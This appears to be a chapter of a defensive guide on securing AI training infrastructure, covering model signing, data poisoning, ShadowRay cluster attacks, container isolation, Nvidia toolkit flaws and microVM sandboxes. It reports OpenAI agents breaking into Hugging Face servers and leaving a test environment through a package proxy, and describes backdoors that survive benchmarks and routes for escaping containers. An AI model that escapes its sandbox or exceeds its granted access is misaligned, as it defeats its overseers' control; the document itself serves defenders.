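A digital signature is a number computed from a file's hash and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. Signing the tested copy also prevents someone from swapping the file between test and release. The secret key has to stay where no notebook or job can read it, or an intruder could sign models too.

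If an intruder gets into the registry and substitutes a model, the production service refuses it because it has no valid signature. The intruder could still put back an older model that the gate once signed and that has a known flaw, so the service should also refuse version numbers lower than the current one.

The signature proves that the file came through the gate unaltered, but it doesn't show how the weights were produced. Suppose someone slipped poisoned documents into the candidate data and the reviewer missed them. Job A then trained on the approved snapshot with the approved code and saved its checkpoints correctly. The model has a backdoor even though every hash matches and the signature is valid. The tests in step 3 are unlikely to catch it, because a backdoor barely affects standard benchmark scores.

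Two gates also give less protection than they would if their failures were unrelated. In that case, if each one caught nine bad changes in ten, only one in a hundred would get past both. But a careful attacker designs a change to look ordinary, and one that looks ordinary to the person reading the data will probably look ordinary in the test results too.

The gates do leave records, though, which matter most after something has gone wrong. If the laboratory discovers poisoned documents in version 14, it can list every job that read version 14, every model those jobs produced, and the people who proposed and approved the data. In the flat laboratory, nobody could show that any model was unaffected.

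### What a flat design gave away: the attacks on Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads machine-learning work over many computers. Any program or person who can reach a Ray cluster's control interface can submit a job, and by design the cluster runs it without checking who sent it. Ray's documentation tells users to enforce security and isolation outside the cluster. When researchers reported the missing check as a vulnerability in 2023, Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, disputed it. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, records the company's position that Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

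Many users ran Ray on the open internet. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* reported in March 2024 that the company had found hundreds of compromised clusters, with signs of attack going back to September 2023. The attackers mostly installed cryptocurrency miners. Oligo used cloud rental prices to estimate that the machines and computing power they might have seized were worth almost $1 billion. The company sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason to treat its totals with care. A non-commercial record, OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024), also concludes that independent researchers had confirmed the exploitation and the harm.

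The second wave was larger. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first reports. Only a portion of these were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys researchers use to watch attackers. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster, and used compromised clusters to search for new ones. They limited processor use to about 60% to avoid notice.

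Cryptocurrency mining costs money but does not change the weights, and neither report documents the attackers altering a model. However, Oligo found that they had access to live AI workloads and could have tampered with models during training. Their access in the two waves closely matches the arrows of the flat laboratory.

| What attackers could reach from a Ray cluster | Missing boundary |
|---|---|
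| The job interface, from anywhere on the internet (both waves) | Default-deny network rules |
| Every machine in the cluster (second wave) | A separate identity for each job |
| A shared disk with 240 gigabytes of compressed code, models and datasets (second wave) | Storage that shows each job only its own data |
| Tokens for overwriting a company's models on Hugging Face (first wave) | A promotion gate as the only writer |
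| The root password of a database behind a live application (second wave) | Separate credentials for development and production |

A firewall around the cluster would have stopped these attacks at the first row. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend one, along with a proxy that makes users sign in before they reach the control interface. They also advise against configuring Ray to accept connections on every network the machine belongs to. These measures keep out strangers on the internet, but they don't change the other four rows for anyone who gets in by a different route.

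SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* covers a second flaw, which gives attackers a different route in, through developers who run Ray on their own machines. Visiting a malicious web page can be enough to let an attacker run commands on the developer's machine and then reach Ray clusters on neighbouring networks. The United States' Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed the flaw as under active attack in August 2026 and gave federal bodies three days to act. Ray 2.52.0 fixes it. If a cluster accepts connections from the whole office network, a malicious page opened on any laptop there could expose the cluster to attack.

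Oligo has linked the second wave to a group whose mining operations go back to 2020 (Mascellino, *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation*, 2026). In the most recent case, from November 2026, intruders again entered through an exposed Ray job interface, installed mining software and replaced the Nvidia component that reports GPU usage (The Hacker News, *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity*, 2026). Lumelsky and Elbaz had earlier seen a cluster whose dashboard showed its GPUs at 0% while a miner was using them. Readings from inside a compromised zone are therefore poor evidence that it is healthy, and the laboratory should compare them with something the intruder can't edit, such as the cloud provider's bill or the power drawn by the racks.

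### How OpenAI segmented its research environment

Large AI companies publish little about their internal security, but OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes the company's systems as of June 2024. OpenAI ran its research on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used Kubernetes, which starts containers and distributes them across many machines. OpenAI's top priority was protecting unreleased model weights, so its security measures mainly aimed at confidentiality, but most of them also limit who can make changes.

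Kubernetes policies gave each workload only the permissions it needed and limited what containers could do and which networks they could reach. Workloads could contact only internet destinations on an approved list, and private connections to cloud services kept that list short. OpenAI ran some higher-risk tasks in a stronger sandbox.

People got access through an internal service called AccessManager, which sent each request to the approvers named in that resource's policy. Policies could be strict or loose. Access to storage holding model weights required approval from more than one person, and grants to sensitive resources expired after a set period unless renewed. Changes to infrastructure code also needed several approvals before they took effect, a protection the ByteDance team seems to have lacked for its training code.

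Two years later, OpenAI rebuilt part of this after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that the company immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload to decide which could resume.

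The changes OpenAI made afterward suggest where the older design was weak. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that accounts hold even when they aren't using them. It now requires stronger sandboxes for workloads that run untrusted code and for software that a malicious model output could compromise. It says it designed the new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. This is OpenAI's own account of its work, some of which was unfinished at the time. OpenAI reports no outside test of the result.

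### Does segmentation slow research down?

Researchers often object that these boundaries do more harm than good. Machine-learning work is largely experimentation, and a researcher who waits two days for permission to read a dataset may lose both the time and the idea. Supercomputer operators have a similar worry. According to HPCwire's account of NIST's work on the zones, availability and computing power matter at least as much as security.

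OpenAI reported in an August 2026 post that meeting the new standards required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of its workloads were still on hold at the time.

Smaller teams have less slack. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how a group at Thomson Reuters, the legal-information and news company, built models by further training openly available ones. With at most three dozen engineers and scientists and 368 GPUs, the group went from first experiments to finished models in three months. Chen and colleagues put the whole development at about $40 million, most of it for reusable research, infrastructure and experiments, and the final three-week run of the larger model at under $450,000, about 1% of the total. In a budget like this one, rules that slow down experiments affect far more of the spending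 than rules that slow down the final run.

A worse problem is that people get around boundaries that annoy them. Suppose a researcher in the segmented laboratory, tired of waiting for the dataset gate, copies a colleague's credential, which allows rewriting the dataset store, into a file on scratch storage. This adds an arrow from scratch storage to the datasets that is missing from the security team's drawing. An intruder in the notebook can now change six parts instead of one without anybody's approval: scratch storage, the dataset store, both jobs and both sets of checkpoints.

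These are good arguments against requiring approvals everywhere, but they apply less to the design described here, because most of its boundaries require no extra work from researchers. The scheduler issues job credentials automatically, snapshots are as easy to read as ordinary files, and jobs are blocked from overwriting each other's checkpoints, which they rarely need to do. Researchers do have to wait at the gates, but a team of a dozen might admit a dataset only once a week and release a model once a month. Inside the experiment zone, they can work as carelessly as they like on approved data.

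Better tools can shorten the remaining waits. In 2024 OpenAI used a language model to suggest narrow roles to staff who requested access, so that they would not fall back on a broad one. People still approved the requests. NIST has drafted security controls for supercomputers that it describes as performance-conscious, but a centre would have to measure how its jobs run before and after adopting them to confirm this.

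Some of OpenAI's delay probably came from rebuilding in a hurry, with models already waiting to train. A laboratory that starts with separate zones avoids that delay, but it has to maintain rules for work it hasn't yet thought of. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that research sometimes requires exceptions, with other controls to compensate. In the laboratory, the colleague's credential on the scratch disk was also an exception, but a much more dangerous one, because nobody had recorded it and it had no end date. If the gate can grant a temporary permission in ten minutes and withdraw it at the end of the week, the researcher has less reason to go looking for a password.

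## What does a container separate, and what does it leave shared?

The zones of the segmented laboratory separate machines from one another, but they don't separate jobs running on the same server. If jobs A and B need four GPUs each, the scheduler may place both on the same eight-GPU machine, where containers usually separate them. A container is a process, or a group of processes, to which the operating system shows a restricted view of the machine. Containers spread because container images, the packages from which they start, make it convenient to move software between machines. How well a container isolates anything depends heavily on its settings.

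### How Linux builds a container

Nearly all training servers run Linux. Its core, the kernel, controls the hardware, and a program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, send data or start another program. To create a container, a program called a runtime starts an ordinary process and restricts it with four separate Linux features: namespaces, control groups, capabilities and system-call filters.

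Namespaces limit what a process can see, and each type covers one kind of resource. A mount namespace gives job A a file tree with only the folders listed in its settings, so job A has no path to job B's checkpoints. A process namespace hides job B's processes from job A, which keeps job A from stopping them or reading their memory. Namespaces also separate the shared memory that data-loading programs use to pass batches of examples to the training program. Without that separation, malicious code in job A could rewrite a batch just before job B trains on it. A network namespace gives the container its own network connections. A user namespace makes the container's root (administrator) account an ordinary account outside the container. Linux's older file permissions already keep one account out of another's files, so namespaces add most where jobs share an account, as they do in the flat laboratory.

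Control groups limit what the process can use: processor time, memory, the number of programs it starts and the hardware devices it opens. If job A's list of allowed devices contains only the first four GPUs, it cannot open the four that belong to job B. The other limits mostly protect availability. Without a memory limit, job A can use up the server's memory, and the kernel may then kill job B's processes. A crash can also help someone who has edited a checkpoint, because the edit takes effect only when a job loads the file, as it does when it restarts from that checkpoint.

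The monitoring software on a GPU server can cause the same trouble. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that reports the temperature, load and errors of a server's GPUs. Outsiders could use the flaw to make the program run out of memory. The security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers with the program open to the internet, and about a quarter of them also exposed the vulnerable part. Lava warned that such an attack could slow training on the same server, particularly where nobody had set strict resource limits.

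Capabilities divide root's powers into about 40 permissions. One allows a program to load code into the kernel, and another to change network settings. A very broad one, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers mounting file systems (attaching a disk or folder to the file tree) and much else. A runtime can remove the capabilities a job does not need, and training needs almost none. Without CAP_SYS_ADMIN, malicious code that becomes root inside job A's container still cannot remount the read-only dataset as writable. Each capability a container keeps exposes more of the kernel to attack. In July 2026 kernel developers patched a flaw that could give full control of a server to anyone with the network-administration capability, which many privileged containers have, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*.

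System-call filters limit which calls a process can make to the kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a training job uses a fraction of them. Docker, a widely used container tool, blocks several dozen by default. MITRE's *Application Isolation and Sandboxing* (2019) recommends filters that block calls such as mount, to defend against programs that try to break out of a container. These filters overlap with capabilities, so they may still stop malicious code from remounting the dataset when someone has granted the container too many capabilities.

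### What containers on one server still share

All containers on a server use the same kernel, so one flaw in it can defeat every restriction that it enforces. Root.cz's Czech news report *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* describes such a flaw, caused by one misplaced exclamation mark, which let a user without privileges become root and leave a container. The developers fixed it on 5 February 2026, and on 8 June Exodus Intelligence published a full technical description covering recent versions of Debian and Ubuntu, two common Linux distributions. Administrators had four months to update before the description appeared, but updating a kernel usually means restarting the server, so a laboratory in the middle of a three-week run has a reason to delay.

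Cybernews also quotes the security company Depthfirst's count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. The danger is smaller than this count suggests, because the kernel's maintainers assign an identifier to almost any bug that might affect security, and few of these bugs let an attacker escape a container. Still, one that does is enough if the laboratory has not patched it. Stronger sandboxes, such as gVisor and microVMs, put another kernel between the workload and the shared one.

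The containers also share the GPU driver, the software that controls the graphics cards. Part of it runs inside the kernel, with the kernel's rights, and serves every container on the machine. Nvidia published the source code of that part in 2022, but the part that runs inside each program is still closed, according to *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026). Outside researchers can therefore check only some of the code that keeps jobs separate.

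Containers that mount the same folder share its contents, whatever their namespaces. A credential passed into a container, such as a password or token, gives the same access to any program inside the container, and usually to anyone who copies the credential out.

An intruder who breaks out of a container gains more access than the segmentation plan allows. In the segmented laboratory, an intruder in job A could change only job A's checkpoints without approval. If they escape the container and take over the server, they also control job B and can use its credential to change its checkpoints.

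### How a GPU gets into a container

A container does not normally have access to a GPU, so most clusters with Nvidia cards use the company's Container Toolkit to provide it. Nvidia's *Release Notes* describe the toolkit's work in three parts.

1. It adds device files, the entries in the file tree through which a program reaches a particular GPU.
2. It adds the driver's libraries from the server. They have to match the driver in the kernel, so the image cannot simply bring its own. The newest drivers also need firmware files.
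3. It runs hooks, small programs that finish the set-up while the container is starting, for example by updating the container's index of libraries.

This makes the toolkit trusted code, meaning code whose failure breaks the boundary. In an ordinary Docker or Kubernetes set-up, it runs on the server with high privileges, before the container is fully closed off, and works on an image that a stranger may have built. The same is true of the runtime. *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* (Velasco) reports three flaws from 2025 in runC, the program Docker uses to start containers, and says that nobody had yet exploited them.

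Since version 1.18.0, the toolkit has by default used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard list of the files and hooks that a device needs. Nvidia has deprecated the older "legacy" mode. The release notes also record bugs that exposed GPUs without an attack. Version 1.18.2 fixed one that gave every GPU on the server to a container that had asked for none, and version 1.20.0 stopped graphics programs from seeing GPUs assigned to others. Control groups have not traditionally limited GPU memory, so one job could use up all of it on a shared card. Version 1.20.1 adds memory limits for each GPU, but they require a recent driver.

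### Five flaws in the Container Toolkit

In September 2024 the cloud-security company Wiz reported a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit that let anyone who controlled a container image break out of the container and take over the server. Wiz warned that in a shared Kubernetes cluster, the attacker could reach the data and secrets of other applications on the same server, or even across the cluster. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) lists data tampering among the consequences. Nvidia released a fix less than four weeks after Wiz's report, but Trend Micro later found it incomplete, according to The Hacker News (2025).

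In February 2025 Nvidia fixed a second flaw that gave a specially made image access to the server's files, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23359*. As part of the fix, the toolkit stopped loading certain libraries from the container by default, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025). Two more flaws followed in July. One let an attacker run code with elevated permissions, and the other could lead to data tampering and denial of service, according to CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), in which the security team of France's research network reproduces Nvidia's bulletin. Administrators who could not update at once could switch off the affected hook.

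The fifth flaw became public on 1 July 2026 and could let an attacker run code, gain higher privileges and tamper with data, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*. The table also covers the GPU Operator, Nvidia's tool for installing the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. The Operator's affected versions come from the UAE Cyber Security Council for the February 2025 flaw and from Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) for the July 2026 flaw.

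| Flaw | Toolkit versions affected | GPU Operator versions affected | Severity (out of 10) | Fixed in toolkit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132, September 2024 | up to 1.16.1 | up to 24.6.1 | 9.0 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359, February 2025 | up to 1.17.3 | up to 24.9.1 | 8.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266, July 2025 | up to 1.17.7 | up to 25.3.0 | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2025-23267, July 2025 | up to 1.17.7 | up to 25.3.0 | 8.5 | 1.17.8 |
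| CVE-2026-24260, July 2026 | up to 1.19.0 | up to 26.3.1 | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |

Using CDI gave only partial protection. The first two flaws did not affect it, and the July 2025 flaws affected it only in versions before 1.17.5, but Red Hat's notice on the 2026 flaw mentions no exception for it. Updating is more reliable, though an administrator who relied on the release notes could have missed the last fix, because the notes describe 1.19.1 as a bugfix release and list no security change.

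Whether these flaws are urgent depends on who can start a container. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates the more severe July 2025 flaw "Important" rather than "Critical" because an attacker first needs local access and low privileges in a containerised environment. On the February flaw, Red Hat argues that its own signed images are safe and that running an attacker's unsigned images is not typical. Both arguments make sense for a company that runs only its own software, but they are weaker for a training cluster, where every user has local access and researchers download images from strangers. Neither Wiz's report nor Nvidia's July 2025 bulletin mentions a real attack that used the flaws.

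*GPUnion* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, July 2025) presents a system through which university groups lend each other idle GPUs. The system runs guests' jobs in Docker containers with Nvidia's toolkit, and the paper says that namespaces, control groups and system-call filters guarantee isolation. That claim is too strong, since Nvidia disclosed two flaws in the toolkit the same month. GPUnion checks the hash of every image before running it and keeps a list of trusted base images, which makes it harder to bring in a specially made image. Wiz concludes more cautiously that containers are not a strong barrier and that systems with several tenants need at least one stronger boundary, such as virtualisation. Wiz sells security products, but the toolkit's record supports its conclusion.

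### Research clusters and Kubernetes

Docker starts containers through a background service that runs as root, so anyone allowed to send it commands effectively has root access to the server. University clusters and supercomputer centres, where many people share machines, therefore tend to use tools without such a service. Nvidia's Enroot runs entirely as the user who starts it. Singularity, whose main open-source branch is now called Apptainer, has no background service either, although it traditionally relied on a small helper program that ran as root. Code that escapes such a container normally has only the user's own permissions.

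Singularity mounts the user's home folder by default, which is convenient but lets a malicious package in the container read and change everything there, including saved keys. Enroot still calls part of Nvidia's toolkit to reach the GPU, but if that part runs with only the user's permissions, a flaw in it gives an attacker little that the user didn't already have. Running containers without root also depends on user namespaces, which give ordinary users access to some kernel code that only administrators could once reach.

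*Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026) describes DHinfra.at, a cluster with a team of about one and a half full-time staff. It serves humanities researchers from several Austrian institutions, who sign in with their existing institutional accounts. Its scheduler, Slurm, starts users' containers with Enroot. The team rejected Docker for users' jobs because its background service is equivalent to root on the server.

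Jobs submitted from the command line run directly on the host server unless they name a container image. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues consider this acceptable on what they call a semi-trusted research cluster. Notebook sessions always run in a container, and virtual machines are available for work that needs stronger isolation. The team uses Docker's root service to run the language models that the cluster offers, but a single trusted account starts those containers.

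Leaving containers optional is reasonable as long as the main risk is honest mistakes by known people. An optional container can protect careful users from the packages they install, but not from a colleague who runs jobs without one, or from someone who has stolen that colleague's password. Linux accounts, the scheduler's limits and an up-to-date kernel protect users from one another. A job run directly on the host can see more of the machine than one in a container, but if each person has a separate account, it still cannot overwrite other people's private files. Shared folders need more care. DHinfra.at keeps its standard images on shared storage, so anyone who can write to that folder could change the software in which everyone else trains.

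On a Kubernetes cluster, users normally have no account on the servers. They submit a job description, and a privileged agent on the chosen server has the containers started. Administrators can therefore reject overly permissive settings at a single point. MITRE recommends doing this with Kubernetes' Pod Security Standards, which restrict a container's access to the host's processes, network and files. A pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes schedules and runs together. By default, however, a standard cluster doesn't enforce these restrictions, applies no system-call filter unless the job description specifies one, and lets every pod connect to every other.

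Sharing GPUs weakens the boundary further. *C8s* (2026), a design for Kubernetes on hardware that protects a workload's memory, explains that pods sharing a GPU on one server all sit inside that server's trust boundary. A boundary around each pod requires giving each one a whole GPU or a whole hardware partition of one. For clusters that share GPUs to keep them busy, this requirement alone often decides which boundary they use.

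DHinfra.at runs only about ten services on a handful of servers, so its team chose not to use Kubernetes. The team would reconsider if it had more than roughly fifteen services or needed to isolate each user's pods. Kubernetes with strict settings confines an ordinary user more tightly than DHinfra.at does, but with default settings it may not.

### One job's settings, line by line

Job A's isolation depends on a short list of settings, whichever tool starts the job. In plain words, a strict version might read as follows.

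| Line | Setting for job A |
|---|---|
| User | An ordinary account, with no way to gain further privileges |
| Mounts | Dataset version 14 and the training code, read-only; a private temporary folder, writable |
| Privileges | No capabilities; system-call filter on; GPUs 0 to 3 only |
| Network | Its own namespace; connections only to the storage service, the scheduler and job A's other servers |
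| Credentials | One token for run A, valid for an hour |

**User.** Many published images run their program as root because their makers never chose another account. Without a user namespace, the kernel treats root inside the container as root on the host. The container's other restrictions still apply, but any gap in them, such as a writable host folder, gives the program administrator rights over whatever it reaches.

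**Mounts.** A loose setup mounts the laboratory's whole shared disk as writable, because this takes one line instead of three and no job fails for lack of a file. Job A can then change the datasets and job B's checkpoints without escaping its container. Mounting the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker, is even worse because anyone with access to it can act as root on the server.

Even stronger sandboxes can fail where they share a folder with the host. In September 2026 Docker fixed two flaws in Docker Sandboxes, its isolated environment for AI agents, that let malicious code inside the sandbox reach host files outside the shared workspace. Users who couldn't update were told not to add writable folders from the host, according to Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026). Job A's list has no checkpoint folder for a similar reason. The job sends its checkpoints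 to the storage service, whose rule against overwriting old ones still applies if an intruder takes over the server.

Most container tools have a "privileged" mode that grants every capability, turns off the system-call filter and opens the server's devices. People use it to get rid of GPU or network card errors, but it leaves the container as little more than a way of packaging software. Granting CAP_SYS_ADMIN alone is also risky. Since version 1.20.1, Nvidia's toolkit can give a container with that capability the device files for managing GPU partitions. The feature is meant for administrators' tools, but a training job with those files might be able to change the partitions that other jobs use.

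A less obvious shortcut is to let a container use the host's shared memory. Docker gives each container 64 megabytes of its own by default, which is often too little for the programs that load training data. Either raising that limit or using the host's shared memory fixes the resulting error, but the latter removes the separation that kept job A's code away from other jobs' batches.

**Network.** Training across several servers needs very fast connections, which are easier to set up if the container uses the host's network directly. Job A then loses its own network namespace. It can reach services that accept connections only from the host itself, often without a password, and a firewall that identifies containers by address can't distinguish job A's traffic from the host's. A container with its own network device takes longer to configure but keeps its namespace.

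A researcher who copies all the settings from their own session into a training job may give it cloud keys, a code-repository password and a token for publishing models. By default, Kubernetes also adds a token for the cluster's control interface, which a training job rarely needs and an administrator can turn off. A malicious package in the job can use these credentials without getting past any namespace or filter. For example, it can sign in to the storage service as the researcher, over a connection that the network settings allow.

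## When is a stronger boundary than a container needed, and what does it cost?

Containers on one server share its kernel, so they are a reasonable boundary only between people who trust each other's code. If jobs A and B belong to the same dozen researchers and run reviewed programs, the hypothetical laboratory gains little from a stronger boundary. It gains more when job A belongs to a stranger or runs commands that a model has just written, because an escape from job A's container would also expose job B's checkpoints.

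The laboratory can use gVisor or a microVM to put a second kernel between the workload and the host, give each tenant a whole machine, or move the risky work to a separate cluster. Tenants who share a GPU need further isolation, since a second kernel does not by itself separate them.

### How gVisor and microVMs add a second kernel

gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, is a kernel written as an ordinary program. When code in the sandbox tries to open a file or start a process, gVisor intercepts the system call and usually answers it without involving the host's kernel. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes its two parts. Sentry imitates a kernel and handles most calls, and Gofer passes requests for files to the host.

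Malicious code in an ordinary container could directly reach the faulty packet-filter function that Linux kernel developers fixed in February 2026. Inside gVisor, the same call goes to Sentry, which has its own networking code, so the attack should fail. But Sentry still relies on the host kernel for some calls, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one of those may get through. The 2025 paper therefore ranks gVisor's isolation below a virtual machine's. GPU work weakens the isolation further, because gVisor has no graphics driver of its own and forwards a program's GPU requests to the host's Nvidia driver, which stays exposed.

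A virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor's hardware isolates it from the host. A program on the host, the virtual-machine monitor, imitates the guest's disk and network card. A microVM leaves out most of the devices that an ordinary virtual machine imitates, so it starts faster and exposes less code to attack. Firecracker is a microVM monitor that uses the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) built into Linux. *Mewz* (2024) attributes Firecracker's faster start and lower memory use to its shorter list of devices. Kata Containers runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine, so a cluster can keep using the same container images.

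An attacker who becomes root inside a microVM controls only that machine's kernel. To reach the host, the attacker must exploit another flaw in the hypervisor, the monitor or the emulated devices. Like a container, a microVM does not limit what a workload does with the access it legitimately has.

### Why Reflection and OpenAI turned to microVMs

Reflection, an AI company, trained its open-weight model Beam with reinforcement learning that produced more than 100 million rollouts in about four weeks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company at first isolated its sandboxes only with gVisor. As the tasks became more complex, including some that used several containers together, a growing number ran into gaps in gVisor's emulation of Linux or subtle bugs. Some of these tasks came from external benchmarks that the company considered high priority. Reflection moved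 the affected tasks to Kata Containers, with Cloud Hypervisor as the virtual-machine monitor, and describes the change as nearly drop-in.

The reason for the move was compatibility, and the report does not mention a break-in or concern about one. Compatibility can still affect the integrity of training. If a correct program fails its tests because the sandbox handles a system call differently from Linux, the grader scores it low and the model learns to avoid a good solution. Reflection kept gVisor for its other tasks and also uses gVisor's networking code to filter the traffic of every sandbox, including those in microVMs.

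OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj set out the company's security argument in a talk on 1 July 2026, which The Stack reported later that month. He said the fastest method was to run the model's commands as ordinary processes on the host, where they deal directly with its kernel. Containers restrict those commands but still share the kernel. gVisor makes a direct attack harder, but an attacker might compromise gVisor first and attack the host from there. With a microVM, an agent that takes over the guest kernel still has to get through the virtualisation machinery. Bhardwaj said escape was still possible but took a substantially harder chain of exploits, and that security had to come before performance.

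His objection to gVisor applies to microVMs too, because both require an attacker to find one flaw after another. They differ in how much of the host an attacker can reach after exploiting the first flaw. An attacker who compromises gVisor can make any host system call that gVisor normally needs, while one who compromises a microVM's guest kernel is left with a hypervisor and a few simple devices to attack. That is a reason to prefer microVMs for hostile code, but it doesn't make gVisor useless.

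However, *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) compared platforms by how much of the host kernel's code they exercise, and found Kata no better than ordinary containers. That measure excludes the guest kernel, which an attacker must defeat first, and the software has changed a good deal since then. Still, a virtual machine also depends on the host's code.

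Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment through a flaw in an internal package proxy. The sandboxes had permission to use that proxy, so a stronger sandbox would not have blocked that route.

### What a second kernel costs

A stronger boundary adds between a tenth of a second and about two seconds to start-up time. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) timed container start-up from request to running program.

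| Runtime | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Docker | 0.57 seconds |
| gVisor | 0.68 seconds |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 seconds |
| Firecracker | 2.4 seconds |

Firecracker's developers had reported a faster start, but they timed only the virtual machine's boot. The paper presents a competing product, Edera, so its results warrant some caution, but its figure for Firecracker agrees with the 2021 comparison, which also found that Firecracker was not the fastest to boot.

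Two seconds don't matter for job A, which runs for three weeks. They matter more in reinforcement learning, where a job may start thousands of sandboxes. Kata would add about 1.3 seconds to each, or roughly 3.7 hours in total for 10,000 rollouts, spread across the sandboxes that run at once. The delay is small compared with a ten-minute rollout, but large compared with the time it takes to check a ten-line program.

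Memory overhead is larger. *Quark* (2023) measured 184.3 megabytes for the guest kernel and monitor of one Kata sandbox running a tiny program. An ordinary container has neither, so it avoids this overhead. *Quark* also presents a rival runtime that needed 11.8 megabytes, so Kata's figure reflects its design at the time, not a minimum for virtual machines.

The best evidence on how this overhead adds up comes from *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that one of the Chinese AI company's servers can host up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. Such densities are possible because sandboxes are idle much of the time, waiting for the model's next command. One production unit of about 160 servers has run around 380,000 sandboxes at once. At the maximum densities, that many containers would fit on 119 servers, but that many microVMs would need 475.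 If each of 800 microVMs used as much memory as Kata did in 2023, their kernels and monitors alone would take about 147 gigabytes, nearly a tenth of the memory in one of DeepSeek's servers. The platform shares memory between sandboxes, which should reduce that.

In the 2021 comparison, networking and memory ran at nearly normal speed in secure containers such as gVisor and Kata, but input and output were slow enough to make these containers the slowest group overall. Virtio-fs, a newer way of sharing files with the guest, could improve this. gVisor has additional overhead because it must handle every intercepted system call. *Goldilocks Isolation* also found that gVisor and Firecracker copied memory noticeably more slowly than the other systems.

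A training job does most of its arithmetic on the GPU and makes relatively few system calls during that work. The performance loss should therefore fall mainly on the programs that read and prepare training data, and a laboratory that stores its dataset in millions of small files will notice it more than one that uses a few large files. These benchmarks timed ordinary programs, so the laboratory would have to time its own job before relying on them.

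These costs are the main argument for ordinary containers. DeepSeek uses them for most software-engineering tasks, where they start quickly and run the usual Linux programs, and reserves microVMs for security-sensitive work and tasks in which the model operates a computer. Cloud hardware can also affect the choice. Amazon kept ordinary containers for its reinforcement-learning sandboxes, partly because microVMs need either bare metal or nested virtual machines. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), however, claims no protection against a malicious neighbour.

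If the laboratory has one engineer to work on security for a month, and job A holds a credential that can overwrite every dataset, narrowing that credential protects more than adding a microVM, because an attacker would use the credential before trying to exploit the kernel. Once the credentials and mounts are narrow, the shared kernel becomes one of the easier remaining routes of attack, and a stronger boundary is worth adding.

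### A whole machine, or a separate cluster

If each tenant has a whole server, tenants don't share a kernel, graphics driver or memory. This needs no new software, and every program runs at full speed. An attacker who escapes a container gains only a machine that the tenant already had to themselves. Tenants still share a network, storage and perhaps the small management computers that control the hardware. The provider also has to clean each machine before the next tenant arrives.

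Giving each tenant separate servers can leave GPUs idle. If two tenants each run a four-GPU job, one eight-GPU server could hold both, but using two servers leaves eight of the sixteen GPUs unused. A tenant who can fill whole servers pays almost nothing extra. Large pretraining runs usually do fill them, so separate servers are the easiest strong boundary for the jobs that produce the most valuable weights.

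A physically separate cluster goes further, since the risky workload shares no servers with training and, ideally, no networks or administrator accounts. DeepSeek's design comes close to this. Training programs run on trusted GPU servers, sandboxes run on other servers, and the only permitted path between them is through an interface server. Code that breaks out of a sandbox reaches a server running other sandboxes. To reach the weights, it would still have to compromise the interface server or exploit another failure in the network rules.

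Reflection also spreads its sandboxes over more than 20 clusters in two clouds, but chiefly because one cluster's control system could not create them fast enough. An intruder with an administrator's password can enter every cluster that accepts it, so separate clusters need separate accounts. Duplicate accounts, monitoring and updates will therefore probably cost more than the extra machines. If the clusters are connected by a single permitted route, all traffic between them passes through it, which makes it an attractive target. The security executive Jason Keirstead told The Stack that standard practice for high-security tests is to put the environment behind a hardware data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction.

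### Sharing one GPU

Tenants who take turns on a GPU each get 250 milliseconds at a time by default with Nvidia's tools, according to *GPUHammer*. Their data can stay on the card between turns, so several tenants' weights may sit side by side in the same memory chips. Software keeps one tenant from reading another's addresses, but nothing physical separates their data.

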